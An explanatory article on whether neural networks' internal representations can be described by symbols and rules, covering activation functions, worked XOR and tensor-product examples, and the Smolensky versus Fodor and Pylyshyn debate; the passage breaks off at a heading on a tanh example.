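# Whether the internal representations of neural networks can be described by symbols and rules

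## What the question asks, and the parts of a network it concerns

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. To make it recognise faces or pronounce words, its makers supply examples rather than instructions, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to the desired ones. Between input and output, the program computes other lists of numbers, called its internal representations, whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. The question is whether these representations can also be described by symbols and rules, meaning discrete concepts ("vowel", "both switches are on") and explicit operations on those concepts ("and", "not", "if ... then").

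The question arose in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. On the classical view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, thinking resembles digital computing, in which a computer produces strings of symbols in sequence according to a program. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, hold that information is stored in the strengths of connections between simple elements, not in symbols. Some accept both views and treat the network as the machinery on which a symbol processor runs, while others would drop symbols from the science of mind altogether.

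One reason to doubt that rules can describe a network is mathematical. The elements of a network apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, and for decades the usual choice was an S-shaped curve that maps any number into a fixed range. The curve can output any value within that range, whereas a rule gives only yes or no.

### Units, layers and activation functions

The element in question is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number of its own, the weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies an activation function f to the sum:

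output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.87, and the unit's activation function turns this into an output of 0.70.

Units are arranged in layers. All the units in a layer take the same list of inputs, and their outputs form the next layer's inputs. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, write a whole layer as f(Wu + b), where u is the list of inputs, W has one row of weights for each unit, b holds the biases, and f acts on each sum separately. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. The training examples contain target values only for the output units, so the values of a hidden layer are a by-product of getting the outputs right.

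The activation function has to be nonlinear for hidden layers to be worth having. A linear function of a linear function is again linear, so a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single one. The two traditional choices are the logistic function, often called the sigmoid, and the hyperbolic tangent:

logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with values between 0 and 1

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), with values between −1 and 1

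The logistic function and tanh are both squashing functions, which map any number into a bounded range. Tanh is the logistic curve rescaled and shifted, since tanh(x) = 2·logistic(2x) − 1. The right-hand side equals (1 − e^(−2x))/(1 + e^(−2x)), and multiplying top and bottom by e^x gives tanh(x). Rescaling the weights and shifting the biases therefore turns a tanh network into an equivalent logistic one, so an argument about one also applies to the other.

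The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) lists approximations for values near zero, where tanh(x) is close to x and the logistic is close to 1/2 + x/4. At x = 0.5 the straight line gives 0.625 and the logistic 0.622, so a unit that stays in this region does little more than pass on its weighted sum. Further out, the logistic of 5 is 0.993 and the logistic of 10 is 0.99995. A unit this close to a limit is saturated and behaves almost like an on/off switch. Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), which made connectionism widely known, notes that a logistic unit could reach exactly 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so its contributors trained their networks towards 0.1 and 0.9.

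The flat ends are also why squashing functions became less common. Training changes a weight in proportion to several factors, including the slope of the activation function. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that the logistic's slope peaks at 0.25 for input 0 and falls towards zero on either side, so a saturated unit hardly learns. The effect compounds in a network with many layers. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reports that the logistic is now rare in hidden units, where most networks use ReLU, GELU or a close variant. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU.

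ReLU, SiLU and GELU are still related to the older squashing functions. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes all three as the input multiplied by a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that itself depends on the input. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, SiLU's is the logistic function, and GELU's is another S-curve, the cumulative normal distribution. The gate is a squashing function, but it multiplies the input, and the output has no upper limit. GELU and SiLU also dip for negative inputs, as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) notes. Raising SiLU's input from −5 to −1 lowers its output from −0.03 to −0.27, so arguments that depend on an order-preserving function (one for which a larger input never gives a smaller output) do not apply to SiLU.

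Designers still use plain squashing units in two places. One is the gates of recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own hidden values back in. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the long short-term memory network as an example for the logistic, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes gating in recurrent networks as the typical use of tanh. The other is the output layer. A network that answers a yes-or-no question commonly ends in a logistic unit, whose value users read as a probability. For more than two classes, designers use the softmax function, which reduces to the logistic for two classes.

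### One network, read twice

The standard small example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute it. To output 0 for (0,0), b must be at most 0. To output 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), both w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be above 0. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore also outputs 1 for (1,1), where the correct output is 0.

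Two hidden units remove the difficulty. Let all three units below be logistic:

h₁ = logistic(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

h₂ = logistic(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

output = logistic(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 0, 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| 1, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| 1, 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Numerically, the network is a composition of three smooth functions with nine parameters, but the table can also be read as a set of rules. A single active input outweighs h₁'s bias of −5, so h₁ is on when x₁ or x₂ is on. Both inputs are needed to outweigh h₂'s bias of −15, so h₂ is on when x₁ and x₂ are on. The output is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. The whole network therefore computes "x₁ or x₂, but not both", and this rule matches the rounded output in every row.

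The rule gives no output for inputs between 0 and 1, but the network does. For (0.5, 0), its output is almost exactly 0.5. The rule also depends on saturation. Dividing every weight and bias by ten preserves their signs and proportions but changes the outputs in the four rows to 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.42. The mixed inputs still produce the larger value, but only by about 0.01, and every output is below one half.

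Training may not produce the hidden units a person would choose. *Parallel Distributed Processing* contains a hand-built network that computes exclusive-or using direct connections from input to output and one hidden unit, which detects when both inputs are on. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network of the same shape, which learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four input patterns, but its hidden unit detected when neither input was on.

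*Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a slightly harder example, "if x then y else z", which a person can build from two ReLU hidden units standing for "x and y" and "not x, and z". A training run of 10,000 passes produced a network that was accurate to within 1% but had weights such as 2.47, −2.74 and 0.0000236. Checking all eight inputs shows that this network still follows a rule, though an odd one. The output is on by default, one hidden unit switches it off unless x is false and z is true, and the other overrides this when x and y are both true. The textbook is therefore a little too pessimistic about this example when it concludes that it is difficult to explain why even so small a network works, and that easily explained weights do not arise in practice. Its warning about realistic networks is harder to dismiss, because they have far too many parameters to analyze this way.

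### Local and distributed representation

In the hand-built networks, each hidden unit stands for one concept, which is called a local representation. In a distributed representation, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define it in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

In an example from the same work, a network receives one of eight items, each with its own input unit, and has to reproduce it at the output after passing it through only three hidden units. Three units are too few for each item to have its own, so training has to find a code. In one run, item 2 became (0, 1, 0), item 3 became (1, 1, 0) and item 4 became (1, 1, 1). The first hidden unit was fully on for items 3, 4 and 7, so it does not stand for any one of them. Other items received codes in which a unit was halfway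 on, such as (0.5, 0, 0). Training often found a purely binary code, but not in this run. Describing each unit as only "on" or "off" would make some of these items indistinguishable.

Networks also develop distributed codes when nothing forces them to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, came to separate consonants from vowels by two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, not by a dedicated unit for each. In a distributed code, learning about one thing also affects similar things. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, changing the weights so that the network associates chimpanzees with onions also shifts its answer for gorillas. Someone looking for symbols can miss a concept by inspecting units one at a time, because the concept may be a pattern across many units.

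### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Rules can describe this network" may mean at least four things, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to establish.

The weakest claim is that some rule system has the same input-output behaviour as the network. This is trivially true on a finite set of inputs, because one can record the network's answer to each input and treat each line of the resulting lookup table as a rule. Duarte and colleagues make the equivalent point about decision trees, which can always memorise a finite dataset by giving every example its own branch. Because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, the table exists in principle for any network with an input of fixed size, so no experiment is needed to establish the claim. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the table would have about 10^1888 lines and would contain no information about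 the hidden layers. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1994 that one can likewise always fit hard and fast rules to a network whose representations have already been described. Marcello Guarini replied that such constructions miss any notion of rule following that is useful for modelling cognition.

The claim that a short rule system behaves the same way as the network is much stronger. What counts as short depends on the vocabulary. For example, parity is the task of saying whether an odd number of inputs are on. A rule language that can count needs only one line for this, while a language that can only list combinations of on and off inputs needs 128 combinations for just eight inputs. The evidence here comes from mathematics, which gives exact translations and limits on their size, and from rules that researchers extract from trained networks and score by fidelity, the share of inputs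 on which the rules and the network agree.

Unlike those two claims, the claim that hidden states correspond to concepts is about the inside of the network. Behaviour alone cannot settle it, because the two exclusive-or networks compute the same function with different hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams found a good example of such a correspondence in a parity network with four inputs and four hidden units. Its sixteen possible inputs produced only five hidden patterns, one for each possible number of active inputs. The targets were only "odd" and "even", so the network developed the count during training. Observing hidden units and mathematically re-expressing their values in terms of concepts both help to assess this claim. Much of the philosophical argument is also about it, including Paul Smolensky's view that rules over familiar concepts are only approximately true of a network.

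The final claim is that the network's behaviour depends on those concepts. Suppose the exclusive-or network above has a third hidden unit that copies h₂ but has an outgoing weight of zero. The copy corresponds perfectly to "both inputs are on", but deleting it doesn't change the output. Holding the original h₂ at 0 while both inputs are 1 raises the output from 0.007 to 0.993, so the network computes plain "or", as the rule predicts. Observing the two units can't reveal this difference, because they have the same value on every input. The most direct evidence about dependence comes from interventions, which are experiments that change an internal state and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that symbolic representations attributed to networks play no part in legitimate explanations of what the networks do, and Daniel Haybron disputed this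 in 2000.

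## The philosophical debate: exact rules, approximate rules or mere implementation

The debate is about whether what a neural network does can be described exactly in terms of the concepts people use, or only in terms of units and weights. Two long papers of 1988 gave opposing answers, and most later contributions respond to one or the other. Everyone in the debate accepts that a digital computer can simulate a neural network, and that an engineer could wire up a network to work as a digital computer.

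### Smolensky's hypotheses

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) starts with a novice solving a physics problem, who recalls a rule from class, applies it and moves on to the next. Rules clearly describe this case, and a program that manipulates symbols step by step is a natural model of it. Smolensky calls the part of the mind that applies rules in this way the conscious rule interpreter. Fluent speech, perception and expert hunches involve no conscious use of rules. He assigns these to an "intuitive processor" and asks what kind of program runs on it.

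The traditional view in cognitive science is that intuition, like conscious rule-following, consists of applying language-like rules in sequence, and that the symbols in those rules stand for essentially the same concepts that people consciously use for the task. Smolensky calls this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. On this view, a physics expert would apply the same rules as a novice, but faster.

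Smolensky rejects this hypothesis, though he says he aims to formulate an alternative, not to refute it. He lists several reasons connectionists had lost faith in it. Programs built on it were too brittle to model human expertise, writing down experts' knowledge as rules proved impractical in many subjects, and researchers had learned almost nothing from it about how the brain represents knowledge.

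His alternative begins with what he calls the connectionist dynamical system hypothesis. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and an equation containing the connection weights governs how the numbers change.

Smolensky adds the subconceptual unit hypothesis, which holds that the concepts people consciously use have distributed representations, each spread across many units, rather than units of their own. He argues that the meanings of units must be more complicated than those of symbols because the operations of units are simpler. A symbolic program can give its symbols simple meanings because its operations can be as complicated as the programmer likes, whereas a unit can only add up its inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. If each unit stood for a single word-like concept and passed activity to units for related concepts, the network might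 model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.

In (8c), his most important claim for symbolic description, he says that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only below the conceptual level, where descriptions use the concepts people consciously use. Simple equations describe how the units affect each other, but an analyst has to work out how whole patterns do, and can usually do so only approximately. A description in terms of concepts will therefore leave something out, be informal, or hold only under idealised conditions.

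This claim is weaker than "rules cannot describe networks". Smolensky expects conceptual descriptions to be useful, and the words "generally" and "tractable" allow exceptions. His claim doesn't follow from the subconceptual unit hypothesis alone. The parity network described earlier spread its count over several units, yet an exact rule over its five hidden patterns was possible. Smolensky notes that in a purely linear network, the laws connecting concept patterns have the same form as those connecting units. (8c) therefore depends largely on the nonlinear activation function.

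Smolensky also explains why the ability of networks and symbolic programs to simulate each other doesn't settle the matter. A conventional program that simulates a network manipulates symbols, but they stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for concepts such as "resistor" or "verb". Conversely, if a network merely carried out a symbolic program that already gave an exact account at the conceptual level, (8c) would be false, which Smolensky says would be a genuine defeat for his research programme.

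A concept's pattern may also depend on its context, which is another reason to expect only approximate rules. Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". Smolensky imagines units for features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction leaves a pattern for coffee in a cup, which includes the porcelain feature. Starting from a can of coffee would leave a pattern without it. The two patterns overlap enough to have similar effects, but a symbol in a conventional program is exactly the same wherever it occurs.

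### A network that obeys Ohm's law until it cannot

Smolensky compares symbolic models to Newtonian mechanics and neural networks to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the motion of everyday objects very well, although the particles in those objects obey different laws. Similarly, symbolic models would be approximately right about large-scale behaviour, and a theory of networks should explain when the approximation holds. He expects the approximation to be good for conscious rule-following but rough for intuition.

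His main example is a network that he and Riley built to answer questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity in the circuit goes up, goes down or stays the same. Another group, the "knowledge atoms", represents combinations of these changes that the laws of physics allow. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so "voltage same, resistance up, current down" is allowed but "voltage same, resistance up, current up" is not. The law allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations for these three quantities. The network has units for the allowed combinations but doesn't contain a statement of the law itself.

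A question fixes the values of some circuit units. The other units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random but tending towards values that fit the allowed combinations, and the randomness gradually falls to zero. A quantity called harmony measures how well the whole state fits the constraints. According to a proof in Smolensky's theory, the network will reach the state of greatest harmony if it has unlimited time. When the question has exactly one right answer, that state is the right answer, so the laws of circuits describe the network's answers exactly. The intermediate steps also resemble reasoning, because groups of units settle on parts of the solution in essentially the same order in which a rule-based program would derive them.

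The match does not hold under other conditions. With less time, the network is more likely to give a wrong answer. If the question gives too little information, the network settles on one of the answers that the information allows. If the question contradicts itself, the network satisfies as many of the laws as possible and, in Smolensky's words, "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to".

The example proves that hard rules can be the limiting case of a process that contains only soft constraints, meaning constraints that others can outweigh. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the designers put the knowledge in by hand and covered only one circuit. It also hardly tests the subconceptual unit hypothesis, because its units represent things that any physics student could name, such as a rise in the current.

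Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), add that soft behaviour isn't evidence against symbols. A rule-based program can use continuously varying quantities to decide which rule to apply, and practical expert systems of the time often did. Several rules can also act at once, and noise in the hardware can make a strict rule system look erratic. How a system behaves when its rules fail is therefore poor evidence of whether it contains rules.

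### Systematicity and the dilemma

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, defended what they called the classical view of the mind, which they defined by two conditions. First, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, mental operations respond to this structure.

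Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast two toy machines. The classical one writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P & Q" appears, it writes P. This works for any P and Q, however long. The connectionist one has a node labelled "A & B" that activates a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the machine would run the same way with any other labels. They argue that this is also true if each node is a pattern over many units, because spreading a representation out doesn't give it meaningful parts.

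Fodor and Pylyshyn's central argument is based on systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could memorise "John loves the girl" without knowing how to say that the girl loves John, but this never happens to native speakers. The classical explanation is that both sentences consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules, so anyone who can handle one can handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument from sentences to thoughts, and also to animals, since they expect that an animal able to learn to pick a picture of a square above a triangle could also learn to pick one of a triangle above a square.

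They make a similar argument about inference. People who can infer from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". But someone could build a network with a separate node for each premise that makes one of these inferences and not the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a systematic network, but they object that nothing about networks requires them to be systematic. They argue that a connectionist who says all minds happen to be systematic networks must still explain why they are systematic, and that the only mechanism known to produce systematicity throughout a mind is a classical one.

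This leads to a dilemma. If a network's representations have no meaningful parts, connectionism fails to explain systematicity. If they do have such parts, and the network's operations respond to them, the network implements a classical symbol system. Connectionism may then explain how brains or machines carry out symbolic processes, but it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory, just as a theory of molecules is not an alternative to geology.

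Fodor and Pylyshyn's position requires symbols with parts and operations that respond to those parts, but not explicit rules. A classical machine must have explicit data structures, such as the expressions on a Turing machine's tape, but engineers can wire its program into the hardware, leaving no written rule inside. Finding no stored rule in a network therefore doesn't refute their position.

Critics attacked the assumption that networks lack structure. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, Chalmers (1990) argued that if being a network were enough to rule out systematic thought, it would also rule it out in a network that implements a classical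 machine, and everyone agrees that such a network is possible.

Chalmers's objection works against the claim that no network can be systematic, but less well against the claim that being a network doesn't by itself explain why a system is systematic. Training might explain it, if the examples favour networks that treat "John" the same way in every position in a sentence. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

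### The past tense as a test case

The English past tense soon became a test case for the dispute. Young children often say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed" or "wented", and finally return to "went". The classical explanation is that the child memorises "went", then learns the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce past tenses from verb stems, and it followed a similar sequence without a separate rule or a list of exceptions.

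Smolensky explains how a network learning past tenses can get "went" right, then wrong, then right again. While its vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, the connections that produce "went" work well. As it learns more regular verbs, it develops strong connections that produce "-ed", and these overwhelm the older ones. Only further training adds connections strong enough to cancel the "-ed" when the input is "go".

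According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Pinker and Prince argued in a long reply that estimating correlations between the sounds of stems and endings neither closely fits the data on children nor explains what adults know. Fodor and Pylyshyn judged that Pinker and Prince had "by quite a lot, the best of this argument".

Some of the model's weaknesses came more from how it encoded words than from its lack of rules. It represented a word as an unordered set of sounds, each with its left and right neighbours. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) points out that such a set cannot distinguish aaa from aaaa, and that many of the published criticisms of the model depend on this encoding. The spellings "banana" and "bananana" also produce identical sets. The model's failures therefore don't show that a network must contain an "add -ed" rule, though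 a perfect record wouldn't have shown that it lacks one either.

### Constituents made by multiplication

Smolensky answered the dilemma by constructing a representation that has parts but is also fully distributed. An example with two units shows why this is difficult. Suppose the pattern for John is (3, 1) and the pattern for the girl is (1, 2). A network could represent both people by adding the patterns, which gives (4, 3), but the sum is the same whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John.

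The tensor product representation keeps track of this by multiplying before it adds. Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, such as agent (the one who loves) and patient (the one who is loved), and a filler for each role. Fillers and roles are both patterns of activity, that is, vectors. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is the list of all products of a number from f and a number from r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum over its roles:

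s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...

Let the agent role be (1, 2) and the patient role (1, 1). Each of the two numbers in a filler is multiplied by each of the two in a role, which gives four products, so the representation needs four units. The verb could also have a role, but this example leaves it out.

| | Filler 1st × role 1st | Filler 1st × role 2nd | Filler 2nd × role 1st | Filler 2nd × role 2nd |
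|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| The girl as patient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum: John loves the girl | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| For comparison: the girl loves John | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. An "unbinding" vector, whose product with the agent role is 1 and with the patient role is 0, identifies the agent. Here it is (−1, 1), because −1 + 2 = 1 and −1 + 1 = 0. Applying it to the first pair of values in "John loves the girl" gives −4 + 7 = 3, and applying it to the second pair gives −3 + 4 = 1. Together these make (3, 1), exactly the vector for John. The same calculation on the other sentence gives (1, 2), the vector for the girl.

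Smolensky proves that this works for any number of roles, provided that each has one filler and that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires at least as many role units as roles in use. If there are more roles than role units, the fillers interfere with each other and accuracy declines gradually. The method also needs many units. The products of 100-unit fillers and 10-unit roles take 1,000 units, and each further level of nesting can multiply that number again.

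As Smolensky says, the proof ignores any limits on the values of units. A logistic or tanh unit can't output 7. Dividing all the values by ten brings them within range, and unbinding then gives exactly one tenth of John, (0.3, 0.1). But if each unit also applies tanh to its value, the same calculation gives about (0.22, 0.09), which still resembles John more than the girl but is no longer an exact multiple of John's pattern.

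Tensor products also describe many networks whose designers didn't have them in mind. When a network has a separate group of units for each letter position in a word, as NETtalk's input does, each role is a vector with a single 1. The past-tense model's encoding is a tensor product with some of the units left out. The formalism is therefore useful for stating hypotheses about trained networks, and researchers have since tested such hypotheses experimentally.

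Smolensky wanted these structures to give useful symbolic descriptions of the information in the network. He intended the network to process that information by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, rather than by applying rules one after another. Such a network would have constituents but no exact symbolic program.

### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), denied that this escapes the dilemma. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". An expression is tokened when it actually occurs, for example in print. Whenever someone writes "John loves the girl", they also write "John". But in the example above, the values for the sentence are 4, 7, 3 and 4, and John's pattern (3, 1) is not among them.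 It appears only if someone performs the unbinding calculation.

Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), says the worry behind this stipulation is about causation. If the constituents are not present in the network, they cannot cause anything that happens there. The network would then violate the condition that operations respond to structure, and its systematicity would remain unexplained.

Tim van Gelder took the opposite view. He had already discussed the role of structure in explaining thought in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). A 1990 paper of his, quoted by Aydede, distinguishes two kinds of compositional structure. In a concatenative representation, the parts occur literally within the whole, as words do in a sentence. In a non-concatenative one, reliable procedures build the whole from its parts and recover them again, but the parts need not occur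 in it. For example, 72 encodes the pair 3 and 2 as the exponents in 2³ × 3², although the digit 3 does not appear in "72" and the 2 appears only by coincidence. Van Gelder argues that the classical view requires concatenative structure, so a network with non-concatenative structure is compositional without being classical.

The four-unit example shows that an operation can respond to structure without first recovering the parts. One such operation keeps the first and third values of "John loves the girl", replaces the second with three times the first minus the second, and replaces the fourth with three times the third minus the fourth. The values 4, 7, 3, 4 become 4, 5, 3, 5, which is the pattern for "the girl loves John". The same operation swaps agent and patient for any two fillers, and neither filler's pattern appears by itself at any stage. Chalmers reported an experiment of this kind,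 in which a trained network transformed encoded active sentences directly into passive ones.

Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the four values are the causes, and that the constituents, John and the girl, exist only in the description. But the recipe works for every pair of fillers because the values have this structure, so the description explains something that a list of individual cases would not. Whether that makes the constituents causes depends partly on one's theory of causation.

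Aydede thinks that both sides are wrong about what distinguishes a language of thought from its alternatives. On Aydede's account, a language of thought is a combinatorial system of representations with operations sensitive to its structure, and whether the parts occur explicitly is a matter of implementation. If tensor products satisfy this definition, they are a new and interesting kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one. Aydede also notes that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue for their claim that operations cannot respond to structure without explicit parts, but leaves open whether the claim is true, because that is an empirical question.

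The debate did not lead the two camps to agree. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) surveys the replies and reports that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity non-classically. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor describes Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees and maintains that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work.

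### Structure without exact rules, and rules without a mechanism

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thought needs representations with syntactic structure, but denied that a mind moves from one such representation to the next by exceptionless rules, whether written down or wired in. The dilemma treats these two ideas together. Deciding what to believe or do can depend on almost anything a person knows, and Horgan and Tienson doubted that any manageable program could capture this. A basketball player choosing where to pass, for example, represents who is where, but weighs many considerations at once. On this view, the regularities that psychologists find are soft laws, which hold other things being equal and have exceptions that cannot all be listed in psychological terms.

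This position resembles Smolensky's (8c), but Horgan and Tienson emphasize structure more. Their position also shows that evidence for symbols need not be evidence for rules. An experimenter might find clear patterns for "John" and "agent" in a hidden layer, but no short set of rules that predicts exactly what the network does with them.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths et al., 2025) argues that the strongest evidence for human minds being symbolic was that people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Neural networks now do similar things, so the paper concludes that these abilities no longer show that the mechanism behind them is symbolic. It still gives symbolic systems an important role. Networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated, such as text in human languages, and a grammar or a logic can describe the problem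 a mind has to solve without being the mechanism that solves it.

Their argument weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that only a classical architecture is known to produce such abilities, because nobody built one into these networks. But it doesn't rule out that training produced classical structure inside them. A network that learned to handle both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" might have developed reusable constituents or many overlapping associations that rarely conflict, and good performance on sentences is compatible with either.

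### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Several of these disputes are empirical. Researchers can measure the fidelity of a set of rules, including on unusual inputs, where errors are expected given (8c). They can test whether training produces systematicity by leaving certain combinations out of the training examples and checking whether the network handles them anyway. They can also replace the part of a hidden pattern that supposedly represents John and see whether the network's answers change to match. If the answers do, Fodor and McLaughlin's worry that such constituents have no effects is much harder to sustain, at least for that network.

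Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. Suppose a network's hidden states were tensor products, and changing a filler always changed the output in the right way. Fodor and McLaughlin would still deny, by stipulation, that the fillers are classical constituents. Van Gelder would call the network compositional but not classical, and Aydede would call it a language of thought. They would differ only about whether a symbol has to be physically present as a separate part.

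## Redescribing units as concepts: exact in linear networks, not in squashing ones

Smolensky's view that rules over familiar concepts are only approximately true of a network depends largely on an argument from linear algebra. He set it out in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's collection on parallel distributed processing (PDP). The chapter treats each concept as a pattern of activity over the units and compares the laws that govern the patterns with the laws that govern the units. The two sets of laws have the same form in a linear network but not in a network of squashing units. This difference doesn't by itself show that a network of squashing units has no symbolic description.

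### Concepts as coordinates

Let x be the list of a network's n unit values. Choose n concepts and write the activity pattern of each one as a column of a matrix P. If the patterns are linearly independent, every state of the network is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way:

x = Pc, so c = P⁻¹x

Each number in c is a concept coordinate, which measures how strongly one concept's pattern is present. In *Harmonic Grammar*, Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990) compare the step from x to c to a rotation that aligns the axes with meaningful patterns instead of single units.

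In a linear network with weights W, the next state is Wx. Substituting Pc for x and converting the result back into concept coordinates gives

new c = (P⁻¹WP)c

This is again a linear network, with weights P⁻¹WP and one unit per concept. Nothing in the derivation is approximate.

For example, take two units and two concepts with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose that each unit's new value is 0.5 times its own old value plus 0.3 times the other unit's. In concept coordinates, concept 1 keeps 0.8 of its strength, concept 2 keeps 0.2, and neither affects the other. The unit values (3, 1) contain concept 1 at strength 2 and concept 2 at strength 1. The update changes the unit values to (1.8, 1.4), which contain concept 1 at strength 1.6 and concept 2 at strength 0.2. The concept network gives exactly the same strengths, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

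The result helps justify models with one unit per word-like concept. Smolensky argues that such a model can be a higher-level description of a network whose individual units don't represent such concepts.

The equivalence requires as many linearly independent patterns as units. With fewer concepts than units, part of the network's state may lie outside all the concepts and still influence them. With more concepts than units, the patterns can't be linearly independent, and the same state has many sets of concept coordinates. The algebra also works for any invertible P, including one filled with random numbers, so it isn't evidence that a particular choice of concepts is the right one.

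### Where the squashing function gets in the way

A squashing network applies a function f to each weighted sum, so its next state is f(Wx). In concept coordinates this becomes

new c = P⁻¹f(WPc)

A concept network of the same simple form would compute f(P⁻¹WPc) instead. The two expressions agree in general only if f(Py) = P f(y) for every list of numbers y. But f acts on each unit separately, while P mixes units.

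Suppose that one unit takes part in two concepts, with the nonzero values a and b in their patterns. Passing through would require

f(ay₁ + by₂) = a f(y₁) + b f(y₂)

On the right, the effect of changing y₁ does not depend on y₂, but on the left it does unless f is a straight line. (Differentiating by y₁ and then by y₂ gives ab·f″ on the left and 0 on the right.) Each unit can therefore take part in only one concept, and with equal numbers of units and concepts, each concept gets a single unit. The scale is also fixed, because f(ay) = a f(y) must hold. The logistic function equals 1/2 at zero, so a must be 1. For tanh, a can be 1 or −1, because tanh(−y) = −tanh(y). P can only relabel the units in a logistic network, but in a tanh network it can also flip their signs.

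Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask slightly more broadly which invertible linear changes before the activation function have the same effect as some linear change, possibly a different one, after it. Every invertible change qualifies when the activation function is the identity, but only permutations of the units qualify when it is the logistic function. With ReLU, each unit can also be multiplied by its own positive number.

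Godfrey and colleagues also tested the consequence on small image classifiers with ReLU units. They applied a random linear change to the weights leading into one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. Permuting and rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. Later layers can compensate exactly for a permutation or a rescaling, but no change to the next layer's weights can undo a rotation for all inputs after the activation function is applied.

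### The tanh example

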